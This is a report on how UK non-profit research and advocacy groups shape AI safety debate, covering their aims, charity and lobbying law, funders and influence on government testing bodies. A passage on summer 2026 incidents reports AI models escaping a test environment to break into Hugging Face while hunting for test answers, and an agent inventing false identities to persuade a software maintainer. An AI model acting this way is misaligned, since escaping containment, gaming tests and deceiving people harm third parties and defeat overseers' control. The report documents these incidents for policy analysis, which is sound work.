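# How non-profit research and advocacy organisations shape public understanding of AI safety in the United Kingdom

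## The organisations and the policy setting

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). In the United Kingdom, non-profit organisations do much of the public arguing about it. They include research centres inside universities, policy institutes that write for ministers and officials, campaign groups that lobby MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures, and a few bodies that train people, bring members of the public together or run communications campaigns. The oldest opened in 2005 and the others from 2012 onwards, some only after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention at the end of 2022.

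The organisations use the term "AI safety" differently. Some use it mainly for catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of an advanced system, or advanced AI causing the death of all or nearly all humans (extinction risk). Others want it to cover everyday harms as well, such as an unfair decision about someone's benefits or a medical tool that gives bad advice. Much of what they ask of government depends on which meaning they use.

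### University centres

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early period. Sandberg worked at the institute and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The institute's first large topic was the ethics of human enhancement. AI became its main topic after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The chapter on AI kept growing, and he published it in 2014 as a separate book, *Superintelligence*. The title is the usual name for a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks.

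According to Sandberg, FHI picked up neglected topics, showed that researchers could make progress on them, and then let others take them over. Its staff also deliberately sought audiences outside universities, including policymakers, entrepreneurs and the general public. Relations with Oxford eventually deteriorated. 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* quotes the closing statement, in which FHI complained of "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy: a freeze on fundraising and hiring from 2020, then a decision in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is FHI's side of the dispute. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

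Cambridge has two centres, both still open. The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set out to create the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, and its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. According to its *About us* page, CSER has a full-time team of fourteen and aims to reduce the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It studies AI as well as biological and environmental risks.

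The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence grew partly out of CSER, whose staff helped to draft the proposal. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* says that it launched in October 2016 with core funding for ten years, and that it aims to make the best of AI's opportunities over the coming decades. Its researchers study much more than extinction. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* lists topics ranging from algorithmic transparency and automated warfare to feminist AI and the effects of AI on democracy. The two Cambridge centres are not a single school of thought, although both now belong to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

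### Policy institutes

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable funder of social research, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018. Its partners included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *About* describes its mission as making data and AI "work for people and society", and emphasises who holds power over the technology. The objectives for 2025–28 in the Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* include one on incentives for managing AI risks and another on redistributing power and opportunity.

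The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), FHI's best-known offshoot, began as a research programme within the Oxford institute and became independent in 2021. It studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, and trains people to work on the question. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI announced its largest group yet of year-long visitors and a new office in London, and listed Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the British government's AI testing body among the places its alumni had gone. These moves are another channel of influence, but their effect is hard to measure because when a former visitor drafts a government paper, nothing in it shows where the ideas came from.

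The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank founded in 2019, works closest to government. Its staff advise officials on extreme risks, among which they include AI and biological threats, and on how the state manages such risks in general. The public would notice little of their work.

### Campaigners, trainers and communicators

ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and leads, campaigns on the single proposition that governments should prohibit the development of superintelligent AI because it could cause human extinction. Since November 2024 its staff have briefed parliamentarians on this in their Westminster offices. By mid-2026 they counted more than 150 of these briefings, another for the Prime Minister's office, and more than 100 parliamentary supporters. ControlAI also has local chapters for citizens and an online tool for writing to one's MP.

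PauseAI UK is the British branch of a movement that started in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. It relies heavily on volunteers, and much of their work is street protest, often outside the offices of AI companies.

Three other organisations are less directly connected to any particular policy. Connected by Data, founded in 2022, convenes panels of ordinary citizens to give people a say in decisions about the data and AI that affect them. BlueDot Impact, also founded in 2022, runs courses for people who want to work on AI safety. Its effect on public understanding is indirect and slow because it depends on what its graduates later do. The Seismic Foundation, which works on communication, studies how different groups of people feel about AI and tries to make the risks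 matter to them.

### What they disagree about

ControlAI and PauseAI UK want to stop certain AI systems from being built, at least for now. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants an independent regulator for AI in general, like those for medicines or aircraft. GovAI, CSER and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience mostly provide expert advice on extreme risks and are less committed to a particular remedy.

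The case for a ban is that if a superintelligent system could escape human control altogether, a fine or product recall afterwards would be worthless, so the law has to act before anyone builds one. Someone who doubts that such systems are near, or that they would be uncontrollable, has little reason to accept this. The argument for a general regulator does not depend on such a forecast. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025), writing as an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, says that AI should be "safe before sale" and that weak rules are already holding back adoption. She cites a study in which most GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. She adds that many police forces have lacked the confidence to take up newer biometric technology without proper safeguards, and that major insurers are trying to exclude AI risks from corporate policies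 because the legal issues are so unclear. In July 2026 the institute went further and asked for a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to hand over models for testing and set conditions for their release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026).

One of the five tests for an AI bill that the Ada Lovelace Institute published in August 2025 concerns who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The definition matters because a regulator that took its idea of safety from national security officials would check whether a system could help with weapons and cyber-attacks, and could approve one that treats benefit claimants unfairly.

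GovAI's researchers also propose a regulator, but a narrower one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends a flexible body that oversees only the most advanced AI development, along with defences against biological threats that AI could help someone design. The reasoning is that the most capable models need enormous computing power, so a rule aimed at them would affect only a handful of companies. The paper also notes critics' fears that such regulation would concentrate power and spend effort on speculative dangers. In a later essay addressed to the new prime minister, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that companies have already agreed to test their models before release and to be open with government about it, so the law would mostly enforce promises they have made.

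These positions overlap more than the slogans suggest. In a policy brief for the UK, ControlAI itself proposed a regulator that would license developers above certain computing power thresholds and forbid specific capabilities, such as unauthorised self-replication and autonomous self-improvement. Nearly all the organisations here favour some form of binding regulation, meaning legal duties on AI developers that the state can enforce. They differ over how many systems it should cover and whether any should be forbidden outright. If Parliament did pass an AI law, several organisations with quite different aims could therefore each claim credit for it.

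### The policy setting since 2023

Extreme risks from AI were a fringe concern in Westminster for most of the 2010s. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the technology's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Successive governments chose to regulate uses of AI through existing regulators and not to regulate the underlying technology. Ministers restated this approach in a white paper in March 2023, adding that specific rules for systems like ChatGPT would be premature. Ritchie and colleagues give a detailed account of this history. They wrote it at GovAI, which has a stake in the outcome, but they rely mostly on public documents.

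Around the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, also American, released a one-sentence statement that put extinction risk from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. That month they also met the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. A £100 million government taskforce had been set up to help Britain build and adopt AI. Sunak shifted its focus towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, to lead it.

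The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 29 signatories of its declaration, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced systems posed particular dangers in cyber-security and biotechnology. At the same time, Sunak converted the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, to test advanced models. He gave it no power to compel anyone, and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". In February 2024 his government conceded that all countries would eventually want some mandatory rules, but kept its approach for the time being. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience replied that there were "considerable risks to moving too slowly".

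Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, promised more vaguely to establish appropriate legislation, but no bill followed. Ritchie and colleagues suggest fear of losing investment, particularly American investment, as one possible reason. In February 2025 the government renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI, and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. For those who want AI safety to include everyday harms, this was a setback.

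Parker reports that by early December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told a parliamentary committee there would be no "big all-encompassing bill". In March 2026 Lewis Silkin's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that an AI bill was unlikely in the King's Speech that May. Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, but lawyers writing on Mondaq in September 2026 saw no move towards a bill from him either, and did not expect another King's Speech before late 2027.

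The AI Security Institute (AISI) has become a serious technical organisation, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding by its own account. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the harm it might do to computer networks, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Access still depends on the companies' goodwill, which the Ada Lovelace Institute criticises. Anthropic later chose not to submit a successor, Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, according to Mondaq.

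In the summer of 2026 several AI companies reported real security incidents involving their own models. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber-security evaluation. The models had used an unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, and were looking for solutions to the test, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Meta reported on 6 August that a wrongly configured test had let one of its models reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability there, and Anthropic reported similar trouble. In tests by AISI, an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions by itself) invented false online identities to try to persuade a software maintainer to accept its code. The attempt failed, and AISI had switched off some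 of the usual safeguards to see what the agent could do, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary use. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the probability above 10% within a decade. The Labour MP Darren Jones sent an open letter to the prime minister asking for the United Nations to step in. Another Labour MP, Alex Sobel, had already introduced a private member's bill (one from a parliamentarian who is not a minister) to prohibit superintelligence.

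### From message to effect

The main difficulty in judging what these organisations achieve is that events they did not cause, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, can also change public opinion. If people in Britain were more worried about AI in September 2026 than in June, the reason might be months of campaigning, the news, or campaigners helping people to make sense of the news. Attributing a change in policy or opinion to an organisation requires estimating what would have happened without it, to show that the change would have been smaller or would not have occurred.

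The British research centres plausibly contributed to the Bletchley summit, perhaps a good deal, but it is much harder to say that it would not have happened without them. FHI and CSER had spent years making extreme AI risk a respectable subject, and CSER's executive director had signed the letter calling for a pause. But both open letters came from American organisations, and three chief executives had put the idea to Sunak in person. ChatGPT had also just reached 100 million users. The House of Lords committee that thought AI risks mundane had suggested a global summit in 2018, and Sunak wanted a role for Britain in the world.

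Organisations seldom express doubt about their own influence. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* credits CSER with creating an all-party parliamentary group on future generations, inspiring a campaign for a bill and changing international norms on the publication of AI research. Anyone can check who set up a parliamentary group, but to establish that CSER changed an international norm, one would have to know how the norm was already changing and who else was trying to change it.

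The supposed influence can be described as a chain. An organisation produces research or a message and sends it through a channel, such as a private briefing, a newspaper, a video or a march. The channel reaches an audience, which may be ministers, other parliamentarians, journalists or the public. Members of that audience then change their opinion, or a policy changes, or neither happens.

Each step can succeed even if the next one fails, so each needs its own evidence. A well-researched report may go unread, and a video may reach a million people who already agreed with it. ControlAI's count of briefings is evidence that its message reached parliamentarians, and its list of supporters is evidence that many were willing to put their names to it. Neither shows how many already held that view, and signing is less politically risky for a backbencher than voting against the government. An experiment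 can test whether a message changes the minds of people who are made to read it, but not whether anyone would have come across it in ordinary life.

The link between opinion and policy is perhaps the weakest. In 2025 Parker complained that the public wanted stricter rules on AI while the government was moving the other way. Governments also sometimes act without public pressure. Sunak created the AI Safety Institute after talks with company heads and two open letters, with no election or mass campaign forcing him to do so. If the organisations' influence ran through a few well-placed advisers, a study of public attitudes could miss it entirely.

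## What charity law allows and who pays

How openly an organisation may campaign for a new law depends on its legal form. Several organisations in this field are part of a charity, which in the UK is a body whose purposes are all charitable in law and benefit the public. Charitable status brings tax relief and considerable public trust, but it also limits an organisation's political activity. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, often called CC9, sets out these limits for England and Wales.

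### What a charity may campaign for

The Charity Commission, the regulator, distinguishes a charity's purposes from the activities it uses to pursue them. No charity may have a political purpose, which means aiming to help a political party, or to secure or oppose a change in the law or in the policy of public bodies, at home or abroad. A single political purpose disqualifies an organisation, even if all its other purposes are charitable. But a charity can lobby for a new law as a means to a charitable purpose. It may meet ministers, brief MPs, organise a petition or promote a bill, as long as its trustees reasonably expect this to further that purpose.

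The rule follows from the requirement that charities benefit the public. To register an organisation that existed to change a law, the Commission would have to decide that the change would be good for the public, and it holds that neither it nor the courts can constitutionally decide that.

Some of the Commission's examples resemble the arguments about AI. It would refuse to register a group founded to oppose a new runway, but would accept an environmental group that opposed the runway as part of wider work. It would also refuse a group founded to protect life by preventing all abortions, since only a change in the law could achieve that. The courts took the same view of an organisation that wanted to end all animal experiments, and added that ending them might harm the public by holding back medical research.

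The Commission counts raising awareness and changing public attitudes as "campaigning", and a charity may do as much of this as it likes in support of its purposes. Seeking a change in law or policy is "political activity". A charity may put all its resources into political activity for a time, but this must never become its sole and continuing activity. Putting pressure on a private company is not political activity, so a charity could urge Google DeepMind to delay a model more freely than it could urge ministers to make the company do so.

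Charity law gives research charities a lot of freedom to campaign for policy changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute can call for an AI regulator because it sees regulation as a way to make the technology work for people and society. As a rough test, the institute would still have a reason to exist if the government created the regulator tomorrow.

University centres are in a similar position. The Cambridge centres are part of a university, which is a charity for education and research, so they work within its purposes. Their researchers can recommend laws and give evidence to Parliament. A centre that gave up research and spent years only lobbying for a pause in AI development would be much harder to defend under charity law.

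ControlAI is different because its stated aim is a prohibition, and it offers MPs a bill to enact one. Only a change in the law could achieve this, so an organisation founded for that aim could not be a charity under the reasoning in the abortion and animal cases. The usual alternative is a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and can pursue political purposes. ControlAI calls itself a non-profit, meaning that nobody takes out the profits. A non-profit need not be a charity, though the Commission has found that many people assume campaigning organisations are charities when they are not.

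A charity with the broader purpose of protecting people from dangerous technology, and with a real programme of research and education, could still ask for the same ban as part of its work. A charity can also work alongside a linked, non-charitable campaigning body. The Charity Commission for Northern Ireland's *Guidance on Charities and Politics* contains the same bar on political purposes. In Scotland, OSCR's *Charities and campaigning on political issues guidance* warns that charities campaigning jointly with non-charities should consider how the partnership will look to the public, and must not let it compromise their independence from parties and candidates.

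Charities also have less freedom in what they tell the public. Their material can be emotive or controversial, but it must be accurate and have a legitimate evidence base. A charity could safely report that some prominent researchers think AI might kill everyone. It would have trouble defending a poster that said AI certainly will. It may publish how MPs voted on an AI bill, but may not tell its supporters whom to vote for.

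### Elections and lobbying

Electoral law applies to campaigners whether or not they are charities. The Electoral Commission's statutory code, *Non-party campaigner* (2023), covers organisations that try to influence a general election without standing candidates. The code took effect on 1 December 2023 (Charity Commission, 2023).

The regulated period is the 365 days up to and including polling day. If a prime minister calls an early election, the period starts before the announcement. The law counts spending during this period on press events, published material, canvassing, market research, rallies and related transport, but only if the activity passes a "purpose test". A reasonable person must be able to regard the activity as intended to get people to vote for or against particular parties, or for candidates who hold a particular position. The Electoral Commission considers whether there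 is a call to action, the tone, the context and timing, and how a reasonable person would see the activity as a whole.

An organisation that intends to spend more than £10,000 on such activity must notify the Electoral Commission first. It must report its spending and donations if it spends over £20,000 in England, or over £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. If it spends over £250,000, it also needs an auditor's report. An organisation based abroad may spend no more than £700, so an American institute could not run a sizeable British election campaign in its own name.

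Most AI safety campaigning falls outside these rules. An ongoing campaign on an issue is unlikely to meet the purpose test, and material sent only to members or people who have signed up for it does not count. ControlAI is not running a regulated campaign if it lists supportive MPs on its website in the middle of a parliament, but it very probably would be if it bought advertisements shortly before polling day urging people to vote for them. Withers' *Electoral Commission publishes new guidance for non-party campaigners* quotes the Commission's advice that a charity which keeps to charity law is in most circumstances unlikely to meet the test.

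The rules on political funding may tighten. Under the Representation of the People Bill, recipients of political donations above £11,180 would have to assess the risk that the money was foreign or illicit, and companies would need a genuine connection to the UK or Ireland to donate (UK Government, *Political finance*, 2026). In September 2026 the local government ministry also promised a new team to examine third-party campaigning and the transparency of political funding (MHCLG, *Protecting UK democracy from hostile actors and foreign interference*, 2026). The bill covers political donations, so it would not normally apply to an ordinary research grant.

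Outside elections, the main transparency measure is the register of consultant lobbyists, which covers almost none of what these organisations do. Under the *Guidance from the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists* (2025), lobbyists must register if they personally communicate with a minister or a permanent secretary (the top official in a department) about government business, are paid to do so on behalf of a client, and are registered for value added tax (VAT). Staff who lobby for their own employer need not register, nor does anyone who lobbies unpaid. Messages to special advisers do not count either, although advisers often decide what a minister reads.

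ControlAI's briefings are not covered by the lobbying register, both because its own staff give them and because most of the people they brief are not ministers. The exemption for in-house staff also covers employees of Google or OpenAI who lobby a minister directly.

Think tanks have no general exemption from registration. A think tank probably has to register if a funder pays for a particular report and expects the think tank to use it to communicate with a minister about policy. General donations and funding for projects whose outcome the funder cannot control are unlikely to trigger this duty. The registrar treats an independence clause in the grant agreement as a sign that the funder lacks such control.

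Estimates suggest that the register captures only a small share of lobbying. Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026) estimates that it covers no more than 4% of the lobbyists named in official records of meetings from 2020, but calls the result inconclusive because the two sets of records are hard to match. The head of the government's ethics watchdog puts the share of lobbying covered at 4–6% in the Ethics and Integrity Commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness*. Wingate's *‘Wholly inadequate’ lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says* reports that the watchdog's July 2026 review called for a register of all lobbying. This would cover communications with special advisers and senior civil servants, and lobbying by the staff of both companies and campaigners. The government promised only to consider the findings,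 and the change would need an Act of Parliament.

### Legal forms and funders

The Ada Lovelace Institute has the best-documented finances. The Nuffield Foundation's *2025 Annual report and financial statements* (2026) lists it as one of the foundation's three centres; the others cover bioethics and family justice. The foundation is a charitable trust funded mainly by an endowment, so it does not have to please a current donor. Its *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that it committed £5 million over five years when it set up the institute. The only relevant figure in the foundation's *2024 annual report published* is the £6.1 million that supported all three centres together, so the institute's own income cannot be read from it.

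American foundations also contribute. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuffield Foundation* page records a two-year grant for the institute, and the Ford Foundation has given it core support for general running costs. Both foundations made their grants to the Nuffield Foundation, the legal recipient.

Much of the money for work on extreme risks comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find how a given sum can do the most good. Many members count preventing human extinction among their highest priorities because of the number of future lives at stake. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy and funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. FHI and GovAI have both received its grants.

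City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create CSER, as one of ControlAI's backers but gives no amount. He has also invested in Anthropic, which could be restricted by the ban ControlAI is campaigning for.

| Organisation | Legal form | What the figure covers | Amount | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuffield Foundation | Charitable trust | All charitable spending | £28.4 million | 2024 | Nuffield Foundation |
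| Nuffield's three centres | Parts of the foundation | Support for all three together | £6.1 million | 2024 | Nuffield Foundation |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Part of the foundation | Founding commitment, over five years | £5 million | From 2018 | Nuffield Foundation |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Part of the foundation | MacArthur grant, over two years | $500,000 | 2023 | MacArthur Foundation |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Part of the foundation | Ford core support, to November 2026 | $250,000 | 2024 | Ford Foundation |
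| ControlAI | Non-profit, by its own description | Backing from Jaan Tallinn | Not given | Not given | City AM |

### Whether funders choose the risks

Critics argue that a few rich donors decide which dangers of AI the public hears about, even without bribery or falsified results. If donors care most about extinction, researchers who study it get posts, produce reports and have time to talk to journalists, while someone who studies AI errors in benefit decisions may not find a salary. After some years there are more experts on extinction than on benefit errors, so a minister or editor looking for an expert is more likely to find one who works on extinction. Press reports of staff working inside government while paid with philanthropic money have intensified the criticism.

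Organisations usually answer that their funders do not control what they publish. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, says in *Our funders* that its partners and funders support its independence from government, universities and the private sector. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that donors dictate conclusions, but a weaker one to the charge that they influence which topics are studied. A researcher may be free to reach any conclusion about extinction risk and still have been hired only because a donor wanted the subject studied.

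Another reply is that much of the funding is public knowledge. The MacArthur and Ford foundations publish the amount and purpose of their grants to the Ada Lovelace Institute, so a sceptical reader can take the grants into account. But this depends on donors choosing to publish, and readers who know who paid still cannot tell what the organisation would have done with different funding.

The strongest argument in the organisations' favour is that AI companies have far more money. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. In an average hour it took in more than the Nuffield Foundation spent that year on all its charitable work, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI told City AM that AI companies were lobbying governments to stall regulation by claiming it would crush innovation. If he is right, philanthropic money pays for a side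 of the argument that would otherwise hardly be heard. This supports having such funders, but it doesn't show whether they favour work on extinction risk over work on everyday harms.

The order of events also counts against the simplest version of the criticism. Bostrom's book had turned FHI towards AI several years before Open Philanthropy made its first grants in the field. The Ada Lovelace Institute and ControlAI have different backers and emphasise different risks, but this could be because funders steer organisations or because each funder picks people who already agree with it. Donors have probably amplified some concerns greatly, but there is much less reason to think they invented them.

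Published accounts do not always show who funds an organisation or what the funders want. Charities publish their accounts through the Charity Commission but need not name every donor. Companies that are not charities file theirs with Companies House, the public register of companies, and small ones can leave their income out of the published version. Neither kind of accounts has to include what donors say privately about what they would like to see next. When money passes through an intermediary fund, the accounts may name the fund instead of the original donor. A university centre's grants go into the accounts of the whole university.

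Even a full list of donors would not show how much an organisation spends on persuading politicians, since a researcher's salary may fund a technical paper one month and a briefing for members of the House of Lords the next. Transparency International UK wants lobbyists to publish the laws and policies they are trying to influence and an estimate of what they spend on lobbying. The public could then at least compare what campaigners and the companies spend on lobbying in Westminster.

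## Research reports and expert advice to government

Much of the money described above pays for advice to ministers and officials. The advice usually starts as a published report. If it succeeds, it becomes a few sentences in a government document, which may not mention the report.

### From a report to a policy

A good policy report gives officials things they can use at short notice, such as a definition, a list of options or sometimes draft wording for a law. Officials need this most when they know little about the subject. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the government's AI taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, only one of the science department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Hogarth gave these figures in the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

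An organisation can also submit its arguments formally. When the government publishes a plan, it normally invites written comments and later responds to them. This process took eleven months for the March 2023 white paper. Parliamentary committees collect written evidence and question witnesses in public. The government is supposed to reply to a committee's report within two months, but it can reject every recommendation.

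An invitation to appear before a committee is a sign of who counts as an expert. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that the House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots, first heard from Hogarth, along with the head of the Alan Turing Institute, a Cambridge professor and the head of public policy at the company Stability AI.

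Private meetings leave fewer records. Campaigners brief backbenchers, while advisory organisations mostly want to meet the officials who write policy. The Ditchley Foundation (2024) published online the discussion paper for a roundtable on Britain's AI strategy involving GovAI and the think tank Demos. An early section sets out definitions of AI to give participants the same technical understanding before the discussion. Whoever writes such a paper chooses the definitions and questions before any official speaks.

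An organisation can lend staff to the government for a time, an arrangement called a secondment. The Taskforce took both founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on new ways of governing technology, on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. Someone on secondment can write the first draft of a policy, which outsiders can usually only comment on.

The UK government seldom shows what its outside commentators changed, even when it names them. It thanked eight expert reviewers in *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. They included Paul Christiano, who had long worked on catastrophic risk, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about warnings of such risk. The government said that the reviewers had only provided comments and that the paper did not represent their views.

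### How researchers trace influence

Political scientists use process tracing to assess whether an organisation influenced a decision. They reconstruct the steps that led to the decision and look for evidence that would be surprising if the organisation had made no difference. They compare texts, check dates, follow citations and interview the people involved.

Matching texts to trace influence works best when they share an unusual phrase or number. In September 2023 the Taskforce warned against AI companies "marking their own homework". Sunak used the phrase in a speech shortly before the summit, and civil society groups used it at the summit in a statement criticising the government's approach. The phrase is a common British idiom, so its repetition is almost no evidence of who influenced whom.

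Labour's manifesto and the history by Ritchie and colleagues both refer to regulating only a "handful" of companies or models. The history was published a year after the manifesto, so Labour cannot have taken the word from it. But Labour could have taken the idea from the 2023 papers that the history describes.

A citation shows that an official knew of a report, but the official may have looked for it after the minister had already decided. Interviews can reveal what happened in a private meeting, but people tend to remember their own part as important, and colleagues are generous to each other. Hogarth credits Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's lone AI researcher, with having "materially influenced" much of what the government did on AI safety. Hogarth's testimony is valuable because he was there, but he was also praising a colleague.

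Even a single term, such as "frontier", can be hard to trace. Ritchie and colleagues connect the idea of frontier AI regulation with a 2023 paper whose lead author, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, also co-wrote their history. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft used the word when they founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The government then put it in the Taskforce's name. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* describes the summit's use of "frontier AI" as echoing the industry's language. Going by the dates, the government could have taken the word from either the researchers or the companies. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also co-wrote the 2023 paper, so the two groups were not separate sources.

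Attempts to trace the influence of advice on policy fail most often because the evidence is not public. Departments rarely publish early drafts, and freedom of information law lets them withhold material about how they formed a policy. Advice that stopped a bad idea may leave no written record. If five organisations recommended the same thing, even a complete archive might not show which of them influenced the decision.

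### The Taskforce, the summit and AISI

Researchers who study extreme risk probably influenced what the government's testing body did more than whether it was created. The evidence is unusually good because Hogarth named many of the people and organisations he brought in.

The Taskforce's first partners included the American non-profits ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and RAND, but none of the British organisations described earlier. Two senior researchers came from British universities, Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge. Others on the team had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

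ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, looking for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. The Taskforce engaged ARC Evals to assess risks just beyond the capabilities of existing models. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth described the institute's tests of April 2024, which covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological knowledge, the strength of safeguards and autonomous systems. The Taskforce's work with ARC Evals, the distinctive type of test and the order of events make a fairly strong case that non-profit researchers influenced the institute's methods.

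At the summit, eleven countries and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing. The governments also commissioned an international review of the science of AI risk, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and AISI provided the secretariat. The review let academics and civil society present evidence to 30 governments, but it did not commit any of them to a policy.

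By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. Its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had helped found GovAI in Oxford and then worked at OpenAI. Her career shows why it is hard to divide credit between non-profits and companies, since she had trained at both and could have brought ideas from either.

Without the non-profits, Britain would probably still have had a government body working on AI, because the Taskforce already had funding and the three leading companies had promised access to their models. But without researchers who studied extreme risk, that body would probably have depended more on company staff and might have taken longer to test whether models could act autonomously. The American partners' role is more certain than that of the British centres, which contributed mostly through people and earlier research.

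AISI has continued to grow, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation increase.

### The controversy over effective altruism

In autumn 2023, journalists began to ask whether the people advising Sunak were too closely tied to effective altruism or AI companies. Politico published a story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on his plans. Just before the summit, The Citizens (2023), a non-profit group of journalists, described the Taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times reported the group's findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023).

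The most detailed allegations concerned Christiano, an advisory board member who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the large effective altruist funder, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, was now advising Christiano's own research centre, the parent of ARC Evals. Byline Times also reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies, and that Bengio's institute in Montreal had taken several million dollars from Google.

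Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First.

Byline Times printed no replies from the advisers. The science department did not respond when the journalists asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, or what the department's conflict rules meant in practice. The Taskforce had said in September that all appointments would comply with the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but its statement did not cover what the advisers had declared.

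Open Philanthropy later faced a similar accusation in the United States. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that its "propaganda money" had turned Americans against the technology. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Opinion in the two countries could differ for many reasons, so the poll cannot show what effect the grants had. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits (Fortune, 2025).

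The British allegations combined two worries. An adviser with money from an AI company might go easy on the industry, while one who fears extinction might want to stop the industry's main project. Critics argued that both would still direct attention to future models and away from the harm existing products were doing. Strict rules for future models might also suit the largest companies, which could afford to comply when smaller competitors could not. The argument about incentives is coherent, but the journalists did not identify a decision that an adviser had changed for someone's benefit.

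The timing also limits how much can be attributed to these advisers. The Taskforce named its advisory board in September, three months after Sunak announced the summit, so the board could have affected the agenda and the choice of tests, but not the decision to hold a summit. Three of its first seven members were senior national security figures, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. They had reasons to care about cyber-attacks and biological weapons that were unrelated to effective altruism.

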